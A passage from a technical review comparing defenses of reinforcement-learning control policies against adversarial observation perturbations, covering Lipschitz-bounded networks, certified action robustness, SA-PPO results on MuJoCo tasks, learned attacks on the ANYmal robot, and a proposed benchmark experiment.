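| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
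| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

With a limit of 10, the Sandwich network withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network did, and the two scored almost the same when not attacked. Against random noise, the gain was less than twofold.

A low slope alone did not make a policy robust. The policy with spectral normalization and a limit of 60 was about 30 times less steep than the ordinary network, yet it lost to an attack half as large. It barely won even on clean images, so a small disturbance was enough to defeat it. At a limit of 100, spectral normalization and Sandwich layers produced equally steep policies, but the Sandwich policy withstood Euclidean attacks twice as large. It also played better without an attack, which again probably explains much of the difference.

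### Guarantees that cover every adversary

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, a Lipschitz limit can prevent an attack from changing the choice at all. Nie and colleagues use this in SortRL, a method for such tasks. Their network gives every action a score, and no score can change by more than $\varepsilon$ if no reading changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them and adds them up with fixed weights that sum to at most 1. None of these operations can increase the largest difference between two sets of inputs.

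Suppose the best action scores 0.50 and the runner-up 0.44. An error of $\varepsilon$ can lower the first score and raise the second by at most $\varepsilon$ each, so the controller picks the same action for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.03. If this holds in every state the controller visits, even the best learned adversary cannot change the controller's actions.

On four Atari games, Nie's group certified more than 99.6 percent of actions against changes of 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The return fell by less than 1.7 percent on average under gradient attacks five times as large. On RoadRunner, an ordinary policy scored zero even at 1/255, while SortRL scored about 41,000 at 5/255.

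A certificate for one attack budget guarantees nothing at larger budgets. SA-DQN, an older method with a smoothness penalty, had all its actions in Pong certified at 1/255. It still won every point at 3/255 but lost by almost 20 points at 5/255.

This kind of guarantee does not carry over to continuous control, because there is no runner-up action for the chosen torque to outscore. Unless the policy is constant around an observation, some small error in that observation will change the torque slightly, and these changes can add up over an episode.

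Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward instead of each action. Their controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its own observations. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far, but the errors of the whole episode together may have a Euclidean length of at most $B$. The proof shows that the worst case is no worse than spending the entire budget on one reading in the first step. If the controller reaches some total reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it therefore still reaches it with probability at least

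$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.99$ and $B=\sigma$, the guarantee is 91 percent. In Pong and on a cart-pole task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended policies actually earned under attack.

The guarantee is weak against an attack at every step. If an adversary shifts all 11 of Hopper's readings by 0.075 for 1,000 steps, the total length of the perturbation is $0.075\sqrt{11{,}000}\approx7.9$. For $B=\sigma$, the controller would have to add noise about 100 times as large as the shift in each reading.

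### What learned adversaries did to smooth policies

The best evidence on continuous control concerns SA-PPO, whose penalty is nearly the same as SR²L's. Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO, training 17 policies per method and reporting the median one. Each cell gives PPO's return, then SA-PPO's. The strongest attack was a learned adversary in every case.

| Task | No attack | Action-change attack | Strongest attack |
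|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 3518 | 1763 / 3045 | 79 / 1286 |
| Walker | 4662 / 4875 | 4507 / 4833 | 336 / 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / 4780 | 918 / 3759 | −213 / 1443 |
| Ant | 5381 / 5367 | 1768 / 5114 | −3107 / 2355 |

The penalty helped on all four tasks, with little or no loss of clean return. But it protected far better against the action-change attack, which it resembles, than against a learned adversary. On Walker, the action-change attack reduced SA-PPO's return by 1 percent and the learned adversary reduced it by 80 percent. On Hopper, the losses were 13 and 63 percent.

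Zhang and colleagues tested increasingly heavy penalties on Hopper, but the return under the strongest attack never reached that of policies trained alongside a learned adversary. With the heaviest penalty, the return without any attack dropped to 1436, from 3705 at the usual setting.

They explain this by distinguishing a network that overreacts to small errors from a strategy that is itself fragile. To isolate the fragility of the strategy, they built a small grid world with a goal and several traps, and computed the optimal policy exactly, without a neural network. An adversary who could report any neighboring cell as the agent's position repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect of the same adversary.

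*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a fragile strategy with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice. Making a walker's steps on the narrow bridge depend less on what the walker sees doesn't lead the walker to the wide one.

Zhang's group addressed fragile strategies by training the policy and the adversary in alternation, and by giving the policy a memory. The lowest returns under any attack were:

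| Task | Smoothness penalty only | Adversary only | Adversary and memory | Adversary, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1076 | 976 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker | 2908 | 2213 | 3219 | 3239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3028 | 2170 | 2485 | 4806 |
| Ant | 2511 | 33 | 716 | 3765 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the penalty alone outperformed training against the adversary without memory on all four tasks, although they write that the reverse was true on Hopper and Walker. On Ant, which has 111 readings, the penalty was also far better than adversarial training with memory. Smoothness is therefore a large part of the defense on some tasks, even though combining the penalty with adversarial training was always best.

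How the policy is trained on the perturbations also matters. BAR-PPO, the method Li's group proposes, uses action-change perturbations, as SA-PPO does. It lets the policy act on the false observations and learn from the resulting reward, rather than only penalizing the change in action. Its worst return was 2699 on Walker, against 997 for SA-PPO, and 3181 on HalfCheetah, against 1443. The two methods were almost equal on Hopper.

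### The same penalty with a different algorithm

Nakanishi and colleagues added the SA-PPO penalty to both SAC and PPO and attacked the policies with several learned adversaries. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the return under the strongest attack.

| Task | PPO | PPO with penalty | SAC | SAC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3018 → 871 | 3617 → 1528 | 3199 → 2979 | 3237 → 2947 |
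| Walker | 3895 → 540 | 4323 → 281 | 5866 → 337 | 5840 → 5180 |
| HalfCheetah | 5917 → −128 | 5613 → 2839 | 10985 → −51 | 6350 → 2026 |
| Ant | 5628 → −404 | 5543 → 3196 | 6583 → −1953 | 6790 → 68 |

On Walker with SAC, the smoothness penalty alone protected the policy almost completely, and it did not reduce the return when there was no attack. With PPO on the same task, the action-change attack hardly affected the penalized policy (4305), but the policy collapsed under a learned adversary. On Ant, by contrast, the penalty preserved more than half the return with PPO and almost none with SAC. On Hopper, SAC withstood the attacks without the penalty.

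Nakanishi's group links the robustness of SAC to its reward for random actions, which earlier theory connects with resistance to disturbances. That may explain the Hopper result, but plain SAC did very badly on the other three tasks. The figures come from one median policy per method and 20 episodes, and several returns under attack vary widely between episodes. Even so, they rule out a general claim in either direction, because the same penalty with the same budget can be sufficient on one task and nearly useless on another.

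The group's own methods use SAC's critic to estimate the worst false observation during training, without training a separate adversary. Under attack, the better of the two versions scored 4647 on HalfCheetah and 2757 on Ant, well above the penalty alone. On Walker it scored 4981, slightly less than the penalty alone.

### Attacks on four-legged robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a learned attack on a physical robot. They attacked a walking controller for the four-legged ANYmal that had been used successfully in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground terrain. The adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and send it misleading speed commands of up to 0.5 meters per second. Both inputs had to change gradually, each by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

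The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers scaled the orientation error down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both settings. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, because the robot's estimator was off by almost that much during an ordinary indoor walk.

Within these limits, false orientation readings, commands, and pushes of up to 15 newtons on the feet did not topple the robot when used alone. Any two of them together did topple it. The hardware result is therefore evidence about combined attacks, and it does not show how a controller of this kind would handle larger or broader falsification of its sensors.

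The adversary did not need to jitter to succeed. Without a restriction, it switched between extreme errors, so Shi's group penalized the Lipschitz constant of the adversary's own network, and the resulting smooth attack still worked. An adversary trained only to minimize the controller's reward learned to spoil speed tracking and raise torques but failed to make the robot fall, so a low return does not always mean a dangerous failure. The successful adversary was instead rewarded for tilting, shaking and overloading the robot.

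The researchers then retrained the controller, exposing it to the adversary in 5 percent of cases. Newly trained adversaries could not topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its speed tracking hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether a smoother controller would have achieved the same without such training.

Simulated attacks suggest where four-legged robots are sensitive. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned attack on the ANYmal and Aliengo robots concentrated its errors on readings of the body's orientation and the front legs, and repeated them in time with the gait. A gradient-based attack spread its errors more evenly, including over readings that hardly mattered. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025)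 also trains an adversary to select which readings to falsify, and tests it on ANYmal on flat, hilly and obstructed ground. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses learned attacks on the controller of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, as training material.

### The missing experiment

Searches of the literature found no test of CAPS, L2C2, LipsNet, LipsNet++, CATS or the gradient penalty for humanoids against a learned adversary. Their developers mostly had other aims. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on such policies mainly tried to reduce oscillation, and Ahn and colleagues tested CATS and its rivals only with random sensor errors. The SA-PPO results are the closest substitute for direct evidence on methods with a spatial penalty, but there is no comparable evidence for purely temporal penalties.

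An experiment to fill the gap could use Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant with the budgets that Zhang, Li and Nakanishi all used (0.075, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15 per reading), so that the results would be comparable with theirs. It would proceed as follows:

1. Train policies with each smoothing method, with no smoothing, and with the SA-PPO penalty as a reference. Use both PPO and SAC, since the choice of algorithm changed the outcome so much in Nakanishi's tests. The overview in *POISE* covers most of the candidates, and the critic-based methods PAVE and POISE belong on the list too.
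2. Adjust each penalty's weight until the policies have nearly the same clean return and smoothness score. Otherwise a method could look robust merely because it walks better or smooths more. Where a method cannot reach both targets, report that as a result.
3. Measure the norm of each policy's Jacobian as well, because the smoothness score does not capture it.
4. Attack every policy in all four ways. For the learned adversary, train several with different settings against each policy and keep the most harmful.
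5. Report the return and the number of falls for at least 20 policies per setting, including the worst policies as well as the median.

If a method uses past observations, the adversary must see them too. LipsNet++ acts on a window of past observations, and an adversary without access to that window will be weaker than it could be, so the test will overstate how safe the filter is.

Comparing the matched policies would separate two explanations that existing results do not distinguish. If temporal and spatial penalties protect equally well at the same smoothness score, smooth motor commands are a useful sign of robustness. If protection instead depends on the Jacobian, designers would have to measure the Jacobian directly. If policies with equal Jacobians still perform very differently under the learned adversary, the remaining weakness lies in the strategy or in how the machine responds.

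A smaller version of the test would take little extra work. Ahn's group has already trained ten policies per method on Hopper and Walker, and training an adversary against a policy requires only running it, not retraining it or reading its gradients.
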